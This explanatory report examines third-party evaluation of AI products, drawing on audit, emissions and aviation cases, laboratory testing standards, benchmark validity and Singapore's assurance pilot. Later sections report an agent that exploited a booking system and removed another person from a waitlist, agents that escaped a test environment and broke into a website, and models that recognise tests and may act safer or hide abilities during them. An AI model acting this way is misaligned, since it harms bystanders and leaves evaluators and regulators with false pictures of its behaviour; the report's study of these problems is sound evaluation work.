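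The manufacturer of the X-ray software would rather report 93 percent than 84. One objection to outside testing is that the manufacturer also has reasons to be honest, because a hospital could sue over a death and stop buying, but this holds only where customers can trace a failure to the product. When the software misses a collapsed lung, the patient waits in the ordinary queue, as they would have without the software, so the hospital may never notice. A more damaging objection is that hiring an outside laboratory moves the conflict of interest without removing it, because the laboratory wants the manufacturer's next contract and the manufacturer wants a pass.

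One objection to the claim about detection is that developers know their products far better than any outsider does. As Fathom notes, evaluators often have limited insight into how an AI model reaches its answers, and the access they get shapes their whole method. Shea Brown, who heads the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says that if a company has built no infrastructure for testing an AI agent, a system that carries out chains of actions, an outside auditor can at best attack it to see where it fails, or test small components and then judge whether the sum is "probably safe". But outsiders don't have to know more than the developer overall. They may have something the developer lacks, such as X-rays from a hospital whose machines it has never seen, and they may report a fault that the developer knows about but has kept quiet.

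An evaluator's findings change a developer's conduct only if someone with power over the developer, such as a buyer, an insurer or a regulator, acts on them. One objection to third-party evaluation is that this often doesn't happen.

Most of the good evidence on these claims comes from outside AI, and the best of it comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to hold qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allowed the board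 to strike off auditors for false reports.

By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Auditing a textile plant properly cost about 40,000 rupees, but the average reported price of an audit was about 24,000, and a plant could buy one for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (200 to 300 dollars). At these prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

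Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, of which they placed 233 at random in a reformed system for two years. The other 240 carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
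- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings and measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

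To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely those readings vary. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks scored zero.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old system and found that the ordinary audits understated pollution. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 93 percent of those plants as within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with some 73 percent falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with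 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported a reading as compliant 18 percentage points less often under the reformed rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop. Some false reporting remained, since auditors in the reformed system still put 39 percent of particle readings just under the limit, while back-checks found only 14 percent there.

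About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the board punished offenders. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity or water in over 70 percent of cases, compared with under 10 percent for plants less than 1.5 times above it. The size of the average effect depends a good deal on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings are genuine.

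This is strong evidence that paying an outsider can leave the conflict of interest fully in place, and that findings change conduct where a regulator punishes violations. It is weaker evidence that bad AI evaluations can be detected. The colleges could check an auditor by repeating the same measurement with the same equipment, but an AI evaluation may have no settled method to repeat, and the developer may have updated the model in the meantime.

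The experiment also tested the reform as a package, so nobody knows how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the researchers did not assign them at random. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues raise the possibility that back-checkers would eventually begin to collude with auditors.

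Gujarat made part of the reform permanent in 2015. The new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a release from J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can, and the plant pays a fixed price (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). India's national rules of August 2025 also call for random assignment, but they leave fees to later guidelines. Under another clause, an auditor's duties include audits that the company itself assigns.

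### Emissions tests in New York

Payment is not the only threat to an evaluator's independence. New York State fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but drivers choose which licensed private garage does the test. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million of these tests, from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, to see whether garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

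Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a garage was associated with a 0.07 percentage point rise in the chance that a car passed inspection, or 0.09 after the researchers allowed for neighbourhood, mileage, age and model. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, this means roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The garages' motive is to keep customers' repair work. Drivers whose car failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a loyal customer can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

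This was an observational study, and areas with many garages differ from other areas in many ways. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a utility. These garages have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Competition also made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to switch garages. Both comparisons suggest that competition for customers causes the leniency, though neither is as convincing as random assignment.

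The New York result suggests that, for AI, a central pool that pays evaluators a fixed fee will not stop developers from seeking out a lenient evaluator if they can still choose. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about their own package. Brundage and colleagues want a large and diverse pool of qualified AI auditors, which would bring in more expertise and reduce reliance on a few organisations. But a larger pool also gives developers more chances to find a lenient auditor, unless someone else chooses the auditor for them.

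### The Boeing 737 MAX

Delegated assessment is less independent than letting a company pick its auditor, because the company's own employees do the assessing on the authority's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on this arrangement when it certifies aircraft. The reasoning is sound, since an aircraft's designers usually know it best.

On 8 March 2017 the FAA approved the first 737 MAX as a changed version of an existing design, the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).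 In both crashes a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what went wrong. JURIST lists its five themes: production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, "conflicted representation", and Boeing's influence over the FAA. Conflicted representation refers to the Boeing employees who performed certification tasks with the FAA's authority while Boeing paid their salaries. In the terms of ISO/IEC 17000, their work was closer to first-party assessment than to third-party assessment.

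The case fits the claim that such a conflict is dangerous, but four other failings were also present, so we can't tell how much of the disaster delegation caused. Concealment might have misled an independent evaluator too. ASIS International, summarising the committee's findings, reports that Boeing kept from the FAA internal test data in which a test pilot had found an MCAS malfunction "catastrophic", while federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. An FAA engineer with no tie to Boeing would not have known about that test either. An evaluator of AI models who works only with what the developer hands over has the same weakness, even without financial ties to the developer.

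### Remedies proposed for AI

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having developers pay their evaluators directly. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or companies that use AI in high-stakes work could pay, or the whole industry could pay through a levy. They find insurers and regulators most promising, since both have reasons to want an accurate answer. However, insurers care much less about harm for which nobody can claim than about losses they might have to cover. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model because so little evidence exists, but they ask for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. A more modest step is to ban fees that depend on the result. They consider this necessary but insufficient, because an evaluator may still expect a favourable report to bring in more work.

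Gujarat's random assignment of auditors is harder to copy for AI. Forty-two audit firms worked there in the first year, and most could presumably do one another's jobs. The non-profits that specialise in evaluating leading AI models are few and small, and their expertise differs. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. Instead of using a lottery, an authority could choose each evaluator for its expertise, which would still take the choice away from the developer. Learning a developer's systems also takes time, so the authority might assign an evaluator for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for auditors of complex companies.

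Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they move between a developer and an evaluator, are limited by the same shortage of experts. Perhaps a few hundred people work full-time on outside evaluation of the leading models, and many experts in the field hold shares in the developers. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the company but allowing recent employees to work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. A lead auditor could then become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. To address this, Brundage and colleagues would have the lead auditor sign the findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

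Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest safeguard to introduce, and the one on which most progress has been made. The AI Evaluator Forum, founded by evaluation organisations in December 2025, has a standard, AEF-1, that requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Forum's minimum conditions also cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal, meaning that an evaluator with a conflict steps aside. Disclosure gives readers a reason to be careful, but doesn't show them how much to discount a result. In Gujarat, everyone already knew who paid the auditors and that the reports were unreliable, but nothing improved until the rules changed.

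These proposals give back-checks less attention than they deserve. A second laboratory could repeat a randomly chosen fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model, if the developer kept that version available.

### Public or private evaluators

Governments could do the evaluations themselves, so that evaluators are not paid by the companies they evaluate. When several governments were deciding what their new AI safety institutes should do, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, in fields such as aviation, telecommunications, finance and medical software. It divided each audit into developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging the evidence, and examined who did each part.

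Public bodies did more where information was sensitive, where checking compliance was expensive, where an industry had few companies, and where the risks were uncertain or could badly hurt outsiders. In aviation they were heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the public body judged only the auditors. Stein and colleagues concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations of advanced AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could handle audits of governance and security, and tests that need only a model's answers.

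The comparison describes who audits but explicitly does not measure whether the audits worked. It assumes that a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. As the 737 MAX shows, a regime can involve a public body in every step on paper while the manufacturer's employees do part of the work.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and speed. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have a stake in the question, but the concern about capacity is still fair. Stein and colleagues thought a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this work. By early 2026 the UK's institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart had far less.

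Private evaluators can also be combined with state control. Gujarat kept its private auditors, but the state took over assigning them to the companies they audited. A government could do the same for AI with a fairly small staff if it had the legal power to make developers accept the evaluator and give it access to their systems. Without that power, even a large state institute has to keep developers willing to cooperate, as a non-profit does.

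## Testing: from test cases to a pass or a fail

An impartial laboratory can still get the wrong result if it tests badly. ISO/IEC 17025, last revised in 2017, is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, and accreditation bodies assess laboratories against it. The standard covers every kind of testing and contains nothing specific to AI, so a laboratory that tests AI products has to work out how each requirement applies to them.

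### ISO/IEC 17025 applied to software

IAS's *Decision Rule in 17025* (2020), a set of training slides from an American accreditation body, lists the technical requirements, which include validating methods, sampling, evaluating measurement uncertainty and reporting results.

Validating a method means showing, with evidence, that it suits the laboratory's purpose. To test the X-ray software, the laboratory has to send the images through the product's own fetching code, or it will not notice files that the code skips. It has to decide whether a flag still counts as a detection if it appears two hours after the image arrives. It also has to establish which patients really had a collapsed lung. A CT scan shows this more reliably than an X-ray, but doctors order CT scans for only some patients, so the laboratory will probably rely on a panel of radiologists. It can validate the panel by comparing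 the panel's verdicts with the CT scans of patients who had both an X-ray and a CT scan.

The method also determines which property the laboratory measures. LNE, a French testing laboratory that says it has done more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, offers three ways to test a robot. In a pure simulation, engineers can vary the surroundings millions of times, but they test only the algorithm. They ignore how long the robot's own computer takes to run it, so a robot that passes could still react too slowly on the ground. Engineers can also put the real robot in front of a 300-degree screen, which also tests its computer and battery, or send it over rough ground.

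Sampling needs a plan, which for the X-ray software means choosing hospitals, machines and patients that match the product's stated purpose. Evaluating uncertainty is harder. ILAC (2021) acknowledges that this practice is less mature in some areas of testing than in others, and AI is one of the newest areas.

The report must identify the method, the customer and the item tested, and give the date the laboratory received or sampled the item, according to NIST's *ISO\IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018). It must describe the item unambiguously, which for the X-ray software means giving the version number and the threshold. For a chatbot built on another company's model, the laboratory would also need to record the version of that model, the settings used and the date of the test, because the supplier may change the model soon afterwards.

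Chatbots are also harder to test because the laboratory has to judge text instead of reading a meter. Older industries have tests that rely on judgment too. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024) gives the example of an examiner who classifies a sample by its smell. The laboratory can't calculate the uncertainty of that judgment, but it can control the sample's temperature and require the examiner to classify known samples correctly at least 99.5 percent of the time. A laboratory could set a similar requirement for the person or AI model that marks a chatbot's answers.

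### 470 collapsed lungs out of 500

When a laboratory reports only a measurement, the customer has to decide whether the product is good enough. A customer who wants the laboratory to state a pass or a fail must agree with it on a decision rule, which ISO/IEC 17025 defines as a rule describing how a statement of conformity will account for measurement uncertainty. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) explains that they should agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another.

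Suppose a hospital group requires the X-ray software to flag at least 92 percent of collapsed lungs. A laboratory tests it on 500 X-rays that show one, each from a different patient, and the software flags 470. The estimate is 94 percent. Another 500 patients would give a slightly different figure, so the laboratory calculates a range of plausible values for the true rate. A standard way to do this for a proportion is the Wilson interval:

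$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed proportion (0.94), $n$ is the number of cases (500), and $z$ sets the confidence level (1.96 for 95 percent). The formula becomes (0.9438 ± 0.0212) / 1.0077, which gives an interval from 91.6 to 95.8 percent. If laboratories repeated the test many times with new patients, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

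The software passes if only the estimate counts, because 94 percent is above the required 92 percent, but it fails if the lower limit of the interval, 91.6 percent, must also reach 92 percent. To pass under the second rule, it would have needed to flag 472 of the 500 X-rays, two more than it did.

How many cases would it take to pass the stricter rule at the same rate? The lower limit of a Wilson interval reaches a required rate $p_0$ when

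$$n \geq \frac{z^2\,p_0(1-p_0)}{(\hat p - p_0)^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.92 \times 0.08}{0.02^2} \approx 707$$

Software that flagged 668 of 710 collapsed lungs would pass, but the manufacturer should still plan for more than 710 cases. If the software's true detection rate is exactly 94 percent, it has only about a 50 percent chance of passing a test with 710 cases, because about half of all samples will come out slightly below the true rate. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the laboratory needs roughly 1,340 cases.

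Collapsed lungs are also rare. If 10 of every 1,000 ordinary X-rays show one, a hospital would have to search about 71,000 to find 710 cases. Proving that a product almost never fails takes far more cases.

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory deciding whether an item passes cannot ignore measurement uncertainty, even if the customer asks it to. UKAS explains why with a measurement of 0.5 against a permitted range of −1 to 1. If the measurement is precise, the item almost certainly conforms. If it is very imprecise, the chance that the item conforms may be only 8 percent. If the laboratory ignored the uncertainty, the item would pass in both cases. Similarly, AI software that flagged 19 of 20 collapsed lungs would meet a 95 percent threshold, although the Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from 76 to 99 percent.

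ILAC and UKAS allow simple acceptance, in which a product passes if the estimate meets the requirement, as long as the parties also limit the uncertainty. For example, the hospital group and the manufacturer could agree that the software passes at 92 percent or more in a test with at least 500 cases. The stricter alternative is a guard band, a safety margin between the requirement and the result needed to pass. Its width depends on how often the parties are willing to pass a product that doesn't meet the requirement.

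| Decision rule | Verdict on 470 of 500 |
|---|---|
| The estimate is at least 92 percent, from at least 500 cases | Pass |
| Software with a true rate of exactly 92 percent would pass about 2.5 percent of the time (lower limit of the 95 percent interval) | Fail |
| Software with a true rate of exactly 92 percent would pass about 5 percent of the time ($z$ = 1.645) | Pass, with a lower limit of 92.005 percent |
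| Four outcomes: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail, fail, with the 2.5 percent guard band | Conditional pass |

The product passes under the 5 percent rule, but so narrowly that it would fail under another respected formula, the Clopper-Pearson interval. The parties therefore also need to agree on the formula before the test, because a manufacturer that could choose the rule after seeing the result could pick one that its product passed.

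The choice of rule also determines who is harmed by mistakes. Under simple acceptance, software that actually detects only 90 percent of collapsed lungs would pass a test of 500 cases about 8 percent of the time, and patients would be harmed. Under the stricter rule, software that detects 94 percent would fail about 60 percent of the time, and the manufacturer would have to pay for another test. A larger sample reduces both risks but makes testing more expensive.

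### Errors that the interval leaves out

The Wilson interval covers only the uncertainty due to chance in which patients were sampled. It assumes that everything else about the test is right. Other errors can easily be larger than two percentage points, and collecting more cases does not reduce them.

The test cases may be unrepresentative. Suppose 400 of the 500 X-rays show a large collapse and the software flags 392 of them, or 98 percent. The other 100 show a small collapse, and the software flags 78 of them. The total is 470, as before. At a hospital where half of the collapses are small, the same software would flag only 88 percent of all collapses.

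The labels may be wrong. Suppose the radiologists who labelled the X-rays overlooked 25 faint collapses, so those patients never entered the sample. If the software would have flagged only 5 of the 25, its real result is 475 of 525, or 90.5 percent. Labelling errors can also lower a product's score, but errors that people and software both tend to make inflate it.

Some of the test material may have been in the software's training data. If 150 of the 500 X-rays were, and the software flagged all 150, it found 320 of the other 350, or 91.4 percent. A laboratory can avoid this problem by using X-rays that have never left a hospital. Avoiding it is much harder with language models, because developers train them on a large share of the public internet, including published tests and discussions of the answers.

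Finally, the test may measure something other than the property claimed. Hospital archives contain many X-rays taken after a doctor has treated a collapsed lung by inserting a tube. Software can score well on these by recognising the tube, but this doesn't help it detect collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who are the ones it needs to find. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that a model for detecting collapsed lungs did much worse on patients without a tube.

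### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A test is valid if it measures the property that people use it to judge. Validity is a bigger problem for language models than for X-ray software, because the properties being tested are vaguer. Radiologists largely agree on what a collapsed lung is, but nobody has an equally settled definition of reasoning or harmlessness.

Evaluators usually compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. By the standards of an accredited laboratory, the rest could not support a pass or a fail even if they measured the right thing. The review covers academic benchmarks, and a commercial laboratory might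 do better, but many developers and evaluators take their tests from this literature.

Developers can also choose which results the public sees, just as a manufacturer could commission five laboratory reports and publish only the best. Chatbot Arena is a popular ranking in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest-scoring one would score about two standard errors above its true level by luck alone.

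Keeping the test items secret is an obvious remedy for both training on the test and tuning a model to it. Dave and colleagues examined this in a simulated AI market with six developers, 51 customer groups and 13 benchmarks over 40 monthly rounds. Each benchmark rewarded some mixture of six abilities, such as coding and communication, and each customer group needed a different mixture. The researchers measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and how well it served the customers whose needs that benchmark matched most closely.

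Making benchmarks private narrowed this gap on most of them but widened it on a few. The private versions also weighted the abilities differently, and the gap widened where the new weighting gave more credit for things those customers cared less about. A benchmark can therefore test the wrong things even if developers can't learn its answers. The simulation is weak evidence about how large these effects are in practice, because the researchers chose the developers' abilities and customers' needs themselves. They present it as a way to generate hypotheses.

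A good result for a model may not carry over to the product that contains it, as with the X-ray files that never reached the model. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* gives the same warning about benchmark scores. But testing a finished product is much more work than running a benchmark, and until recently little public information existed on how outside testers would do it.

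### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a pilot of third-party testing for generative AI applications. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 organisations that had built or deployed such applications worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The rules required an organisation that had neither built nor deployed the application to run technical tests on all of it. Applications had to be in use or intended for use, which excluded demonstrations. Nine were in full production and seven were in limited release. The applications included an airport's chatbot, a bank's email generator, and software that summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital.

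Deciding what to test was itself difficult. Inaccurate or incomplete output was the most common concern, and testers examined it in 15 of the 17 applications. Standard benchmarks were little help here because no public benchmark contains questions about one company's internal documents. Testers used benchmarks in five cases, mainly for general risks such as offensive content. More often they simulated unusual situations (ten cases) or built test data for the specific application (nine cases). In seven cases they used red-teaming, deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

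Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Because planning took up so much of the time, most tests were small, with a few hundred cases, though two testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands. At 300 cases and a success rate of 94 percent, the Wilson interval is about five and a half points wide, so a test of this size can detect a bad application but can't distinguish a good one from one that is nearly good enough. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, which suggests that most companies can afford a basic outside test.

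Some of the statistics in the report need checking. In a guest article, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99 percent confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01 percent of the time. Testing with 10,000 prompts would reveal such a failure only 63 percent of the time, and reaching 99.99 percent confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

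Marking the answers was the other main difficulty. In most of the projects, testers used a language model for at least some of the marking, and in most they also used people. A model marks faster and without fatigue, but its mistakes distort the result. If 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong and the model marks 40 of those as correct, the chatbot scores 94 percent instead of 90. A contributor from PwC, one of the testing firms, also warns of bias when the marker and the chatbot come from the same family of models, although PwC had not observed this in its own tests. As a safeguard, testers usually had people mark a sample of the same answers and compared the results.

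Someone has to define a good answer before anyone can mark one. One common measure of a chatbot is "faithfulness" to its source documents. AI Verify Foundation points out that faithfulness can mean that the documents support every statement, or merely that they contradict none. If a hospital's chatbot invents a rule that the documents don't mention, it fails by the first definition and passes by the second. Two laboratories using different definitions could therefore both report 95 percent faithfulness without having measured the same thing.

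SoftServe tested an application at Changi General Hospital by checking its intermediate steps as well as its final output. The application extracts key facts from a patient's reports and recommends how to monitor the patient. SoftServe compared the extracted facts with a version that experts had checked, then ran them through the decision tree in the medical guideline to find the correct recommendation. Ordinary code could do these comparisons, so the result depended less on a language model's judgment. Unlike a final score, the comparisons could also show which step had failed.

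The pilot's biggest limitation is that IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but as a result the report doesn't show how many of the 17 applications worked well, or whether the outside testers found faults the companies had missed. Some companies also chose their own tester. The pilot shows that outside testing of finished applications is feasible and gives a realistic picture of the work, but provides no evidence of how much good the testing does.

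Its successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 as a permanent programme. Each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. Participants do not receive regulatory approval. By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17, because the latest group had 13. One of the 13 was a chatbot at Changi General Hospital that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis and drug doses.

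Singapore is also trying to turn this experience into common methods. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes its proposal for an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. If the proposal succeeds, laboratories will have a published method to validate their own work against. Most of the pilot's testers used proprietary tools and had no such method.

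Only three of the pilot's applications used a language model to run an agent. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes a starter kit for testing agents that IMDA released in October 2026. Testers using the kit check whether the agent reached the right outcome and how it got there, including the tools it used, the information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. In an Australian case, an agent asked to book a gym class exploited a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. Testers who checked only whether the agent got its user into the class could have recorded a success.

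Agents can also affect the world outside the test, so laboratories must contain the agents they test. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software.

### Products that behave differently when tested

Every test described so far relies on the product behaving in the laboratory as it does in use, which Volkswagen's diesel cars did not do. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The accusation covered about 482,000 cars in the United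 States, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

American law calls such a mechanism a defeat device. More generally, a product has test-dependent behaviour if it responds to signs of being tested and so behaves differently than it would in ordinary use under otherwise similar conditions. The difference need not be intentional. Doing worse in harder conditions doesn't count as test-dependent behaviour. For example, a car that emits more on a steep hill than on a flat test track doesn't meet the definition, though the test may be unrepresentative.

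In the Volkswagen case, the laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust correctly. Testing a thousand more cars in the same way would have given a more precise but still wrong estimate of emissions on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit.

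The X-ray software could have the same problem by accident. Suppose the laboratory removes patients' names from the image files, and the software switches to a slower and more thorough analysis whenever the name is missing. The laboratory will then measure better performance than hospitals get. A careful laboratory would insert some of its test X-rays, with realistic invented names, into a hospital's normal flow of images.

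A language model can behave differently in tests than in real use without any line of code that an inspector could find. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models records of conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The leading models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. By 2026, researchers considered it a practical obstacle to safety testing that models can recognise tests and possibly behave differently in them.

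A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, just as a student who knows they are sitting an exam may still answer honestly. But a model that is more careful when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. A model that hides a dangerous ability during a test will look less capable than it is, and its developer may release it with too few safeguards. In both cases, the interval around the score describes how the model behaves in tests, while a buyer or regulator wants to know what it can do and how it behaves outside them.

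Evaluators have most reason to worry about test-dependent behaviour when a pass depends on the model not doing something, as it does in most safety tests. If a model solves a difficult problem during a test, it can solve that problem, whatever it believed about the situation. If it doesn't do something dangerous, that is much weaker evidence of what it can do, because it may be unable to do it or may only have refrained.

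Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use, but a more capable model may detect subtler differences. The closest equivalent to testing a car on the road is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of what it does for real users. The company that runs the product has to keep detailed records and share them with an outsider, and customers' privacy limits what it can share. In Singapore's pilot, no tester was able to use live production data.

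## Measurement that agrees between laboratories

Two competent laboratories can test the same version of a product and report different numbers, even if the product behaves identically in both. If one finds that the X-ray software flags 94 percent of collapsed lungs and the other finds 89, the hospital manager needs to know whether they measured the same thing and whether either made a mistake. For mass or voltage, metrology can answer these questions with a defined quantity, a reference that everyone accepts, a chain of calibrations from the reference to the instrument in use, and a stated uncertainty at every step.

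AI evaluation has little measurement that agrees between laboratories. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that current measurements of AI risks generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins.

### A kilogram on its way to a factory

Since 2019 the definition of the kilogram has rested on a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of nature, and no longer on a metal cylinder kept near Paris. A national metrology institute can turn the definition into an actual mass with a Kibble balance. Its operators send a current $I$ through a coil in a magnetic field until the force on the coil holds up the object's weight. They then move the coil through the same field at speed $v$ and measure the voltage $U$ that this generates. The strength of the field and the length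 of the wire cancel out, which leaves

$$m = \frac{UI}{gv}$$

where $g$ is the local acceleration due to gravity. Quantum effects link the voltage and the current to the Planck constant.

The institute uses this mass to calibrate metal weights. A calibration laboratory sends its best weight to the institute, which returns it with a certificate stating its mass and the uncertainty. The laboratory then calibrates its everyday weights against that one, and a technician uses an everyday weight to check the scales at a coffee-packing plant. Suppose these steps add uncertainties of 0.02, 0.1, 1 and 50 milligrams. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is 50.01 milligrams. Nearly all of it comes from the plant's scales, so an owner who wants to fill bags more accurately should buy better scales.

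*Measurement Traceability* (Hazarian, 2026) formally defines a result as metrologically traceable if records link it to a reference through an unbroken chain of calibrations and show how much uncertainty each calibration adds. One missing certificate or unstated uncertainty breaks the chain. People also use "traceability" loosely for any record of where something came from. A log of who changed the X-ray software's threshold fits this looser meaning, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether 94 percent is right.

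Even the best realisations of the kilogram in different countries disagree slightly, so since 2021 national metrology institutes have passed on a consensus value calculated from comparisons between those realisations.

### Looking for the same links in AI evaluation

The easiest link for evaluators to supply is a definition of the measured quantity. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU. It recommends that evaluators define precisely what they will measure before they start, state what they leave out, and measure any components separately. For the X-ray software, evaluators would have to specify details such as the smallest collapse that counts. Without such a definition, the results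 of 94 and 89 percent could both be correct.

One of several candidates for a reference is a held-out dataset, which developers have never seen. It resembles the reference materials that chemists use, such as a bottle of blood serum with a certified amount of cholesterol. If the dataset contains X-rays, their labels would need a stated uncertainty, as the cholesterol figure does. Unlike a one-kilogram weight, which stays useful however many manufacturers know about it, a dataset stops being a fair reference once developers have trained on it.

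A reference model would be a frozen model with an agreed score. A laboratory would test it before testing a product, and if it scored five points too low, something in the laboratory's set-up would be wrong. But a set-up that works for the reference model may still mishandle another model. A third option is to make the procedure itself the reference by having every laboratory use the same fixed test harness, the software that sends the questions, sets the limits and scores the answers.

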